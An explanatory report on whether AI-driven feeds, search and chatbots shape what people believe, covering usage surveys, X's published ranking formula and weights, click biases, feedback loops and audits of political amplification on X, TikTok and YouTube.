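# Whether AI filtering of information shapes what people believe

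## What AI filtering is, and what would show that it shapes belief

AI filtering is the use of trained software, called a filtering system, to choose, order or reword the information that reaches a person. Most people encounter it in a feed, a search engine or a chatbot. A feed shows items without the user having to ask a question. Someone who opens Instagram sees a dozen of the thousands of posts the app could have shown, in an order that a ranking model (a trained model that scores items) produced for that user. A search engine responds to a query. Someone who types "is creatine safe" into Google gets a page of links, often with a short AI-written summary above them. A chatbot gives a single reply rather than a list of sources to pick from. Someone who asks ChatGPT which of two phones to buy doesn't see what the reply omits unless they ask again. The AI summary on a search page is a hybrid,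 since it appears in a search engine but a language model writes it, as in a chatbot.

Nobody could read everything that people post in a day, so some selection has to happen. The dispute is over slant, meaning systematically favouring some messages over others, and whether it changes what people believe, buy or vote for.

### Learned slant and operator selection

Ranking models learn from behavioural data, such as what users clicked, liked, replied to and watched. In training, the model predicts what each user did across huge numbers of these records, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The model can learn something close to the rule "show this man football" from his clicks, without an engineer writing it. The language models inside chatbots are trained in a comparable way on text. They first learn to predict the next word in vast collections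 of writing. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, then makes them more likely to give the kind of answer that raters preferred.

Each system also has an operator, the company or person that runs it. The operator chooses the training data and the goal of the training, can add rules on top of the model's scores, and can change any of this without telling users. An operator can most easily change a chatbot's behavior through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see.

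Suppose readers of a local news app click on crime stories twice as often as on reports from the city council. A model that learns from those clicks will put crime near the top, and the city will look more dangerous in the app than in the police statistics. This is a learned slant, which the model picks up from its data without anyone intending it. Now suppose the app's owner has money in a housing development and tells the engineers to push down stories that criticise it. This is operator selection, a deliberate choice to promote, hold back or reword certain messages.

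An outsider sees only the output, which can be the same whatever caused it. Critical stories about the development may sit at the bottom of the feed because the owner gave an order, or because readers find planning disputes dull and scroll past them. An overnight shift suggests that somebody changed a setting, but operators also retrain their models and switch to new versions overnight. Firm proof usually has to come from inside the company, as source code, a leaked instruction or an employee's testimony.

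The boundary is also somewhat blurred. Training a model on clicks rather than on what people say they value is a decision, even if the operator did not foresee the result. An owner who discovers the tilt towards crime and keeps it because it is profitable has arguably started to select it. The distinction still matters for remedies, because better training data might fix the first app's problem but would do nothing about an owner's order. A story that never appears has the same effect on the reader in both cases.

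### Four links from slant to belief

The claim that AI filtering shapes belief is really a chain of claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The system is slanted.
2. The slant changes what people actually see.
3. People do not notice it.
4. What they see changes what they believe or choose.

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new tram line, and a search engine ranks pages from the "yes" campaign above those from its opponents. A researcher can document this order by searching for "tram vote" from a clean browser. To call the ranking slanted, though, the researcher must choose a baseline for an even one, which could be equal numbers of pages from each side, pages in proportion to their quality, or the order a rival search engine gives. Different baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same results page.

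An audit of the search engine can establish that its results are tilted, but it would show the same tilt whether or not anyone's vote changed. Most residents may type the name of their local newspaper and go straight there, in which case the order of the campaign pages doesn't matter to them. Some of those who do see the tilted page may notice that every top result comes from the same campaign and scroll down to look for the other side. A resident who suspects nothing may still vote as she would have anyway, because the tram would run under her bedroom window and she made up her mind last year.

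Noticing a slant does not necessarily prevent it from influencing someone. A person can recognize an advertisement and still buy the product. But people who do not detect a slant have no reason to discount it or look elsewhere, and they cannot object to it. Evidence on awareness is therefore more relevant to how well people can protect themselves, and whether they have consented to the influence, than to whether influence is possible.

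### How many people these systems reach

Usage figures set an upper limit on how many people a slant could reach directly, though they cannot establish any of the four links. The broadest figures come from the yearly *Digital News Report* by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. The 2026 edition draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Social media and video networks have become the most common way to get news online, reaching 54% of respondents, against 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026).

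The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,166 US adults in the last week of August 2026 and found that 59% get news from social media at least sometimes. Facebook (40%) and YouTube (34%) are the most common regular sources, ahead of TikTok (20%) and X (10%), according to the center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). Among adults under 30, the TikTok figure is 39%, up from 9% in 2020, as Matsa reported in *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (2026). Few people depend on feeds alone. In the same survey, 63% said they get news from television at least sometimes (Atske, *News Platform Fact Sheet*, 2026), and each additional source a person uses reduces the influence a slanted feed can have on them.

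Search reaches more Americans than social media does. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten get news from search engines at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. A slanted search engine would therefore distort how people correct what they picked up elsewhere. AI-written summaries are now a normal part of that checking. According to Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 77% of US adults see them at least sometimes and 59% often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Eddy adds that the rise may reflect more summaries, more people noticing them, or both.

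Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Haner (2026) reported in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults in a Pew survey get news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, but 65% never do and only 1% prefer them to other sources. Across the Reuters Institute's 48 markets, 10% use them for news weekly, up from 7%, with no growth in the US. The two US results may differ because Pew asked about use "at least sometimes" rather than weekly, and ran its survey later in the year. Before the November 2026 election, only 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot for information about it, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

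These numbers understate how much people use chatbots, because most of that use is not for news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary of the main results by one of the institute's researchers, reports that 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. The share was 20% for advice and 9% for news. Someone who asks about a mortgage or a medicine is using the answer to make a choice, but would be unlikely to describe it to a pollster as news.

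How often people read the original source also matters, since someone who never does has only the system's wording to go on. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026), 9% of respondents across 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the underlying news source. That is fewer than half of the users. The true share could be lower, because people remember their own clicking poorly and may want to sound diligent.

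All of these surveys are limited by what people remember and recognise. In Pew's survey, 9% of respondents could not say how often they see AI summaries. The answer "gets news on Facebook" also covers both posts that a ranking model picked and pages that the user went looking for.

### How to read the evidence

Researchers audit a system by putting the same query to a search engine from many fresh accounts, asking a chatbot the same questions hundreds of times, or recording real users' feeds and comparing them with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Audits are the natural way to test whether a system is slanted. Those that record real users' screens also show whether the slant reaches anyone, but no audit can show that it changed anyone's mind.

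Comparing the opinions of people who use different systems does not show that filtering shapes belief either. Among Pew's respondents, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to get news from TikTok, Instagram and Reddit, and Republicans are slightly more likely to get it from Facebook and X. If people who read news on X were more conservative than people who read it on TikTok, the feeds might have made them so, or they might have picked the site that suited them. Age differences between the groups would complicate the comparison further.

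An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning each participant to, say, an algorithmic feed (one that a ranking model selects and orders) or a chronological one. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. The result may not fully carry over to ordinary life. A mock search engine in a laboratory may exaggerate an effect, because participants read the page closely and have no other sources to consult, and a study of a few weeks cannot capture effects that build up over years.

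Researchers report effects on choices in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. The share of Americans who get news from chatbots rose from 9% to 15%, an increase of 6 percentage points. The same change is also an increase of two thirds, which sounds much larger, so it helps to check which figure a headline uses.

Opinions measured on a scale need another unit, the standard deviation (s.d.), which measures how much answers vary between people. Suppose that people rate a party from 0 to 100 and the s.d. is 25 points. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average. An effect of 0.1 s.d. is a shift of 2.5 points, which would move someone from the middle of the population to a rating above about 54% of it. That is a small change for one person, but it might matter across an electorate that splits 50.5 to 49.5. An average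 shift of 2.5 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 25 points and the rest stayed where they were.

It is easy to read too much into a null result, in which a study finds no clear difference. If the true effect is 0.1 s.d. and a study has 500 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the groups by √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.06 s.d., which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.12 s.d. in either direction. A study of that size would miss the effect about two times in three, so a null result from it rules out only large effects. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 0.04 s.d., and the study would almost certainly find the effect. A null result from the larger study is therefore evidence against an effect of 0.1 s.d., though the true effect could still be 0.02 s.d.

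An experiment can also miss a feed's influence if participants get the same material elsewhere or if the experiment starts too late. Several large experiments that switched users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one found little change in political attitudes. That result is equally consistent with a feed that has no influence and with one that had already changed users' attitudes before the experiment began. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, from Scimex, describes an experiment in which users' views shifted when researchers turned the algorithm on but barely moved when they turned it off, which gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously.

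## How a ranking model learns from what users do

Outsiders can study X's algorithmic feed, For You, more closely than most because the company publishes much of its code. On 10 January 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to release the current code within a week and again every four weeks. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) dates the first release to 20 January. Updates followed on 15 May and 13 August. The January and May versions included the formula that orders the feed but not its numbers, which X added in August. These releases let readers trace a post from when someone writes it to when it appears on a stranger's screen.

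### From a few thousand posts to 35

Suppose Ana, who has 400 followers, posts at eight in the morning that her bus has once again not come. An hour later Ben, who has never heard of her, opens X, and its software starts to assemble his feed.

The system begins by gathering candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes to its code. One, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts that Ben follows. Ben doesn't follow Ana, so her post can only come from the other source, Phoenix, which searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix turns Ben's history of likes, replies and other reactions into a list of numbers, turns every post into a list of the same length, and picks the posts whose lists best match his. To measure the match, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If Ben has been replying to complaints about trains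 all week, a complaint about a bus has a good chance of being picked. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, puts the total from both sources at a few thousand posts.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts Ben wrote or has already seen, posts from accounts he has blocked or muted, posts containing a word he has muted, and old posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the August release, gives the age limit as 48 hours, although the limits in the walk-through differ by source of candidates. Ana's post is an hour old, so it passes either way.

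The ranking model, also called Phoenix, now estimates how Ben would react to each remaining post. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots run on, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. It uses Ben's recent reactions and Ana's post to calculate separate probabilities that he will like the post, reply to it, repost it, follow her, mute her, report her and so on. X listed the same 15 actions in January and May. The walk-through counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds Ben will spend looking at the post. The model scores each post separately, so the other posts that passed the filters do not affect Ana's result.

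### Adding up the predictions

A feed needs a single order, so the software has to turn all these probabilities into one number. X uses a weighted sum over every action:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Reactions that X wants to encourage have positive weights, while blocking, reporting and the like have negative ones. Antipov lists these values, among others, from the August release:

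| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

The weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5), so people soon concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The weight is multiplied by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and the number of reports the post has already received is not part of the calculation. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to count at all.

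In an example with two posts, only two actions and invented probabilities, Ben is more likely to like post A than post B, but more likely to reply to post B.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| P(reply) | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Score if a reply weighs 13.5 | 0.025 + 0.027 = 0.052 | 0.005 + 0.054 = 0.059 |
| Score if a reply weighs 5 | 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035 | 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025 |

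The code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023 gives replies a weight of 13.5, which puts B first. The August 2026 release uses a reply weight of 5, which puts A first, though nothing about Ben or the posts has changed. The order of the two posts flips at a reply weight of 10. The like weight was 0.5 in both releases. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 figures.

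It is unclear when the lower reply weight took effect. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that all 30 ranking weights in the 2025 version of the code had a default of 0.0 and that X set the real values elsewhere. The cut that became public in August 2026 could therefore have happened at any point in the previous three years. The reply weight is also not always 5. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code adds 15 to it when Ben and the author follow each other and the post is an original rather than a reply or repost. With a weight of 20, B again scores higher, by 0.085 to 0.065.

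The weights have kept changing since then. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the code from early December, puts the weight for a like at 0.708 and for "not interested" at −55.72, after four successive increases in the size of that penalty.

The model learns its probabilities in training, so they can bring a learned slant into the feed. People at X choose the weights, which set how much each predicted reaction counts. Li and Gao also distinguish predicting what a viewer will do from deciding how much each reaction is worth. X's statement that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" refers to the prediction step. People still set the weights by hand, and anyone who can edit one file can reorder the feed without retraining the model.

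*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several adjustments that the software makes after calculating the sum. The software multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts, and of replies and reposts from followed accounts, by 0.75. Suppose Ana, whom Ben doesn't follow, wrote post A, and a friend he follows wrote B as an original post. A's score falls from 0.035 to 0.026, barely above B's 0.025. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. If Ana already has a higher-scoring post in Ben's feed, A drops to 0.016 and ranks below B.

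The software might also lift Ana's post. It can move one post per feed up to around 15th or 16th place if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has fewer than 1,000 views. Another step spreads out similar posts. The top 50 then go through a final check for spam, violence and other such material, which is stricter for authors Ben doesn't follow. Ben sees 35 posts.

### What the sum does for low-credibility posts

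In a weighted sum, a high chance of one reaction can make up for a low chance of another. Under the 2023 weights, raising the predicted chance of a like by 27 percentage points added as much to a post's score as raising the predicted chance of a reply by one point, however few replies the post was likely to get. Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility. They argue that it helps misinformation, because people tend to share false stories on impulse and the sum lets those quick reactions make up for a lack of considered ones.

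They started with 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election and rated each post's credibility by the reputation of the websites it linked to. They could do this for only 2.2% of the posts. Among posts with the same total engagement (any recorded reaction, friendly or hostile), replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes on the average low-credibility post and 46% on the average high-credibility post.

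To isolate the effect of scoring posts by a weighted sum, researchers built a small version of the 2023 ranking model and ran it in a simulation, changing only the scoring rule. The most effective alternative multiplied each score by a factor between 0 and 1, which was lower when the model predicted few replies and quotes. Depending on how strict they made it, this rule reduced low-credibility posts' share of total exposure by roughly 3% to 8% in relative terms. When they kept the sum and changed only its weights, 74% of the 2,083 combinations increased that share, and only 1% achieved even half the alternative rule's reduction.

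The August 2026 weights made no statistically clear difference to the credibility gap. They also barely changed the order of posts: the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.995, where 1 would mean identical. Posts A and B above swapped places because I chose their numbers to make that happen, but pairs like them must have been uncommon in the simulation.

The simulation's findings have several limits. High-credibility posts still reached more people, both in the simulation and on X, where the average low-credibility post got about a third as many views. The "help" is measured only against a rule that requires replies. The simulation also counts replies as considered reactions, though a reply on X can be a one-word insult. The result did hold under three other ways of dividing up the reactions. The credibility labels rate websites rather than individual claims, and when Li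 and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, their rule pushed misleading posts down slightly less than the rest.

### Why clicks are a poor measure of interest

The probabilities in the sum are only as good as the behavioural data used to estimate them, and users can only react to what an earlier version of the system showed them.

Position bias is the tendency of people to look at and click what sits near the top, whatever its merit. A simple model splits a click into two parts:

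P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(wanted if seen)

Suppose a news app ranks a story about a football transfer first and one about school admissions tenth. Of 1,000 users, 900 see the football story and 200 scroll down to the school story. The football story gets 90 clicks and the school story gets 50. A model that learns from raw clicks will treat the football story as nearly twice as attractive, even though only 10% of the users who saw it clicked on it, compared with 25% for the school story.

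The correction divides each click by the chance that the user saw the item, a method that engineers call inverse propensity weighting. A click in first place counts as 1/0.9, or 1.1 clicks, and a click in tenth place as 1/0.2, or 5. Averaged over many users, the chance of being seen cancels out:

P(click) / P(seen) = P(seen) × P(wanted if seen) / P(seen) = P(wanted if seen)

The operator still has to find out how much more often people see some positions than others. One way is to show the same story in first place to some randomly chosen users and in tenth place to others. If 9% click it in first place and 2% click it in tenth, people see the first position about 4.5 times as often. Ratios like this are enough to put items in the right order, even if nobody knows the exact percentage of users who see each position.

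Dividing by small numbers makes the estimates noisy. In the example, chance alone would typically shift the football figure by about 1 percentage point and the school figure by more than 3. For an item that only one user in a hundred sees, a single accidental tap counts as 100 clicks. The model also assumes that position affects only whether people see an item. If people also click the first item more readily because they trust whatever comes first, dividing by the chance of being seen removes only part of the bias.

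Popularity bias favours items that already have a large audience. If 5% of a video's 100,000 viewers like it, it has 5,000 likes, while a video liked by 8% of its 1,000 viewers has 80. A system that ranks by total likes will promote the less appealing video. Using rates instead of totals removes that error, but the model's predictions are still likely to be worst for obscure items and for people with unusual interests, because training reduces the average error across all records, and most records concern popular items and common tastes.

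Popularity can affect which posts X's software gathers as candidates before it ranks them, but it cannot directly enter the weighted sum, which contains no like count. Mick reads the code as giving strangers another way to find a post after its first like and again after its 32nd. Two equally good posts could then have very different audiences because one got an early like from a friend.

The correction fails for posts that nobody saw, because it would require dividing by zero. The lack of clicks on those posts doesn't show whether users would have loved or hated them. Posts that are seen often get little feedback too. In Li and Gao's election data from X, the median post had 17 views and no likes, replies, reposts or quotes. The model has to estimate the appeal of such posts from similar ones, and if its estimate is too low, it will rarely show them and so rarely collect the evidence that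 would correct it.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items to find out how people react to them, rather than because the model predicts they will do well. X's boost for small authors is a form of exploration. Some of the posts shown this way will be dull, so an operator that measures success by this week's engagement has a reason to limit exploration.

### How feedback loops work

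The model selects what people see, their reactions become training data, and the next version of the model uses that data to select what they see next. This feedback loop can turn a chance result early on into what looks like a strong preference.

A hypothetical app covers two topics, football and local politics, which its users like equally. They click on 10% of the stories they see about each. By chance, 600 of the first 1,000 stories the app shows are about football. After each round, the app divides the next 1,000 stories between the topics in proportion to the square of each topic's clicks. The squaring represents how a ranking gives the leading topic the best positions as well as more of them.

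| Round | Football shown | Politics shown | Football clicks | Politics clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 692 | 308 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 | 835 | 165 | 84 | 16 |
| 4 | 962 | 38 | 96 | 4 |
| 5 | 998 | 2 | 100 | 0 |

By the fifth round, politics has almost disappeared, and the click records appear to justify this. If the app divided places in direct proportion to clicks, the accidental imbalance would be milder but would stay at 60 to 40 forever. If the app divided clicks by displays, it would find a click rate of 10% for both topics after the first round and could return to an even split.

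A feed can also change what people like, and more accurate measurement does not correct for that. Suppose that weeks of football in the feed raise the click rate for football to 12%, while the rate for politics falls to 8% because users lose track of who is who on the council. A model that measures these rates perfectly will still show more football. This second kind of loop matters more to whether filtering shapes belief, because it changes what users like and know, not only the data recorded about them.

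Researchers first studied both kinds mostly through mathematical analysis and simulation. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated systems that trained on reactions to their own recommendations. Users' behaviour grew more alike than their tastes warranted, and the users were no better off. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019) analysed mathematically what happens when exposure changes users' interests, and found that steady random exploration and a growing supply of new items slow the drift to extremes. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) simulated repeated rounds of recommendations using film ratings. Popular films were recommended more with each round, and the effect was generally stronger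 for users in the minority group.

Designers build the feedback loop into a simulation, so its results don't establish how large the effect is on a real platform. Lee and Hosanagar (2019), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomised experiment at a large online retailer and found that recommendations based on other customers' behaviour concentrated sales on fewer products. This did not necessarily mean that individual shoppers bought a narrower range, because many were branching out to the same products.

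Evidence from YouTube points to a weaker loop than the simulations suggest, at least for politics. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, trained automated accounts on the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept copying the user's actual choices, while others followed only the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan tilt after about 30 videos. A loop that a user can undo in 30 videos is much weaker than the runaway process in the table. However, the experiment can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes and therefore what they choose to watch, because bots have no tastes to change.

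Li and Gao never retrained their model on the reactions its rankings produced, so their simulation leaves open whether a feedback loop forms on X. Some features of X's published code should weaken any such loop. If most posts drop out after about 48 hours, no single post can keep gaining reach for months, although an author or a topic still can. The boost for small authors brings in new evidence, and the discount on repeated authors limits how much of a feed one account can fill. Users can also push back by choosing "not interested", which carries a heavy weight.

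People who write posts are also part of the feedback loop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out, about the 2023 release, that publishing a formula can help people game it. Anyone who knows that a predicted reply is worth ten times as much as a predicted like has a reason to end every post with a question. The model then learns from the replies to those questions. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to Mick, X's own description says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards the post's rank. One switch in the ranking code is missing from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is in force.

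## What feeds amplify, and where the slant comes from

X's published code shows how the company scores a post, but which posts come out on top depends on what people write and how others react. To find out, researchers have to collect the feeds themselves. They then calculate amplification, which is how much more often a kind of content appears in the algorithmic feed than in a baseline feed, usually the chronological one:

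amplification = (share of algorithmic feed ÷ share of baseline feed − 1) × 100%

A kind of post that rises from 1% of the feed to 2% is amplified by 100%, while one that rises from 40% to 50% is amplified by only 25%, even though the second increase adds ten times as many posts.

### How outsiders collect feeds

One method relies on volunteers who install a browser extension that can read the pages they open. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. The extension hid each person's algorithmic feed and copied its first ten posts, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in shuffled order. Both lists were collected for the same person at the same time,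 so age, party and choice of accounts cannot explain why they differ.

The algorithmic feed reflects what the person has liked and replied to, so the method shows what the feed delivers to real people but not how much of it their own habits caused. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them. Volunteers may also differ from typical users. In this study, 56% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

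Test accounts, also called sock puppets, avoid the problem of habits because researchers fix how each account behaves, then record what the platform recommends. If a Republican and a Democratic account behave as mirror images and one still gets a more one-sided feed, the account holders' tastes cannot be the reason. But test accounts are new and behave more simply than people do, and platforms often detect them. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) started 567 runs for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* but could use only 323, partly because TikTok's bot detection shut some down.

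In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make test accounts more lifelike. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and had the language model GPT-4o act them out on 1,120 X accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024. For each post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts visited both feeds daily, for a total of more than 200,000 post views. A language model may not react as a person would, and X may treat a three-week-old account differently from one with years of history.

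### Anger, hostility and what users wanted

In the 2023 Twitter data, the largest difference between the two feeds was in anger. Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed 0.47 s.d. more of it than posts in the chronological feed, and the gap rose to 0.75 s.d. among political posts. Algorithmic posts were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 s.d. each. Readers felt angrier (0.27 s.d.) and thought slightly worse of the other side (0.17 s.d.) right after reading them. Milli and colleagues got similar results for the posts' content when GPT-4 did the labelling, so those results don't depend on how participants interpreted the posts.

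The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Participants rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher overall, by 0.06 s.d., but its political picks lower, by 0.18 s.d. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. At least on politics, users' stated preferences did not match their behaviour. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts they thought a feed should put first.

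When the researchers re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by those answers, the top ten were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because the new order dropped posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make a feed more one-sided, although the test may exaggerate this. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the 20 posts, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from.

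*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected both feeds through a browser extension. Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering 19 values, and the researchers scored posts on the same values. Posts from accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but the posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them.

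In *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article for a general audience in Fast Company Middle East, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and to demote posts about looking after people, being dependable or protecting nature. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, an overlapping team (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked 188 feeds by values that users had chosen. The new rankings were almost uncorrelated with X's (the average rank correlation was 0.06).

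Epstein and colleagues think replies cause the mismatch. People mostly like posts that fit their values, but they often reply to posts that don't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But in the last weights X published before the study, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post is shown more posts like it. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported part of this account, calling the reply prediction the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said a recent boost for replies to friends' posts had, by his own figure, cut it by an order of magnitude.

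The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which strengthens the loop. But the study was observational, and the researchers didn't change the reply weight to see whether the mismatch shrank. A simpler explanation may be that the algorithm promotes tradition, rules and safety to everyone. People who care less about those values, who in the US are probably more often Democrats, would then get a worse match whether or not they ever reply. Epstein told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts on X might also be part of the reason.

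### Which political side gains

Evidence of a rightward tilt on Twitter predates Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) used a randomised experiment in which the company kept about two million users on a chronological feed. The study compared how far politicians' posts travelled with and without the algorithm in seven countries. Some parties reached an audience three times as large with the algorithm, and mainstream right-wing parties tended to gain more than mainstream left-wing ones.

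A similar tilt appeared in 2023, under Musk's ownership. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the algorithmic feed contained 19.9% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 58.1% fewer posts from traditional news outlets.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, went back to the feeds that Milli and colleagues had recorded and asked which accounts gained. They worked out how many right-leaning accounts people would see if the algorithmic feed mirrored the accounts they followed, and compared this with what the feed showed. Democrats saw 105% more right-leaning accounts than expected and Republicans only 13% more, which looks like a feed that targets Democrats. The underlying counts, converted into shares of all accounts in the feed, suggest otherwise:

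| Participants | Right-leaning share expected from follows | Right-leaning share in algorithmic feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7% | 14% | +7 points |
| Independents | 22% | 29% | +7 points |
| Republicans | 50% | 57% | +6 points |

All three groups got nearly the same addition. The percentage for Democrats is so large because they followed few right-leaning accounts to begin with.

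The AI agents that ran accounts on X after the 2024 election encountered something similar. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Kind of post | Share of chronological feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
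| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |

The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left- and right-leaning accounts, raising their share of the feed from 14.9% to about 18.4%. It did not boost left-leaning posts comparably, and it reduced their share for right-leaning accounts. Morosini and colleagues interpret the equal boost as a "level effect", a shift that applies to everyone regardless of their politics. Toxic posts rose sharply only for left-leaning accounts. A low starting share might explain part of that rise, as it did for the Democrats above.

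These figures may understate X's influence. The agents chose whom to follow from accounts that X suggested, so X also influenced the chronological feed used for comparison. That feed already contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, though the mix of personas could have contributed to this.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024), another audit of X during the 2024 campaign, found that left-leaning test accounts saw more of left-leaning users and right-leaning accounts saw more of right-leaning ones. This finding is compatible with the level effect, despite seeming to contradict it, because the baseline was the feed of politically balanced test accounts. A tilt that affects every account equally would be in that baseline too, and would cancel out. X could have been matching people with their own side while also pushing everyone's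 feed somewhat to the right.

Test accounts work especially well on TikTok because the algorithm picks nearly everything a user sees. In the 2024 audit, each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days on its For You feed. According to an earlier version of the TikTok paper, Republican-trained accounts got about 11.8% more videos from their own side than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The tilt appeared in New York, Texas and Georgia, and came mainly from videos attacking the other party. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up 23% of the distinct videos recommended, but they found no significant difference in partisan make-up between these and a large sample of the rest.

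Platforms can lean in different directions. A researcher who worked on the TikTok audit told PsyPost that the same team had earlier found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left in the US (*TikTok's algorithm exhibited pro-Republican bias during 2024 presidential race, study finds*).

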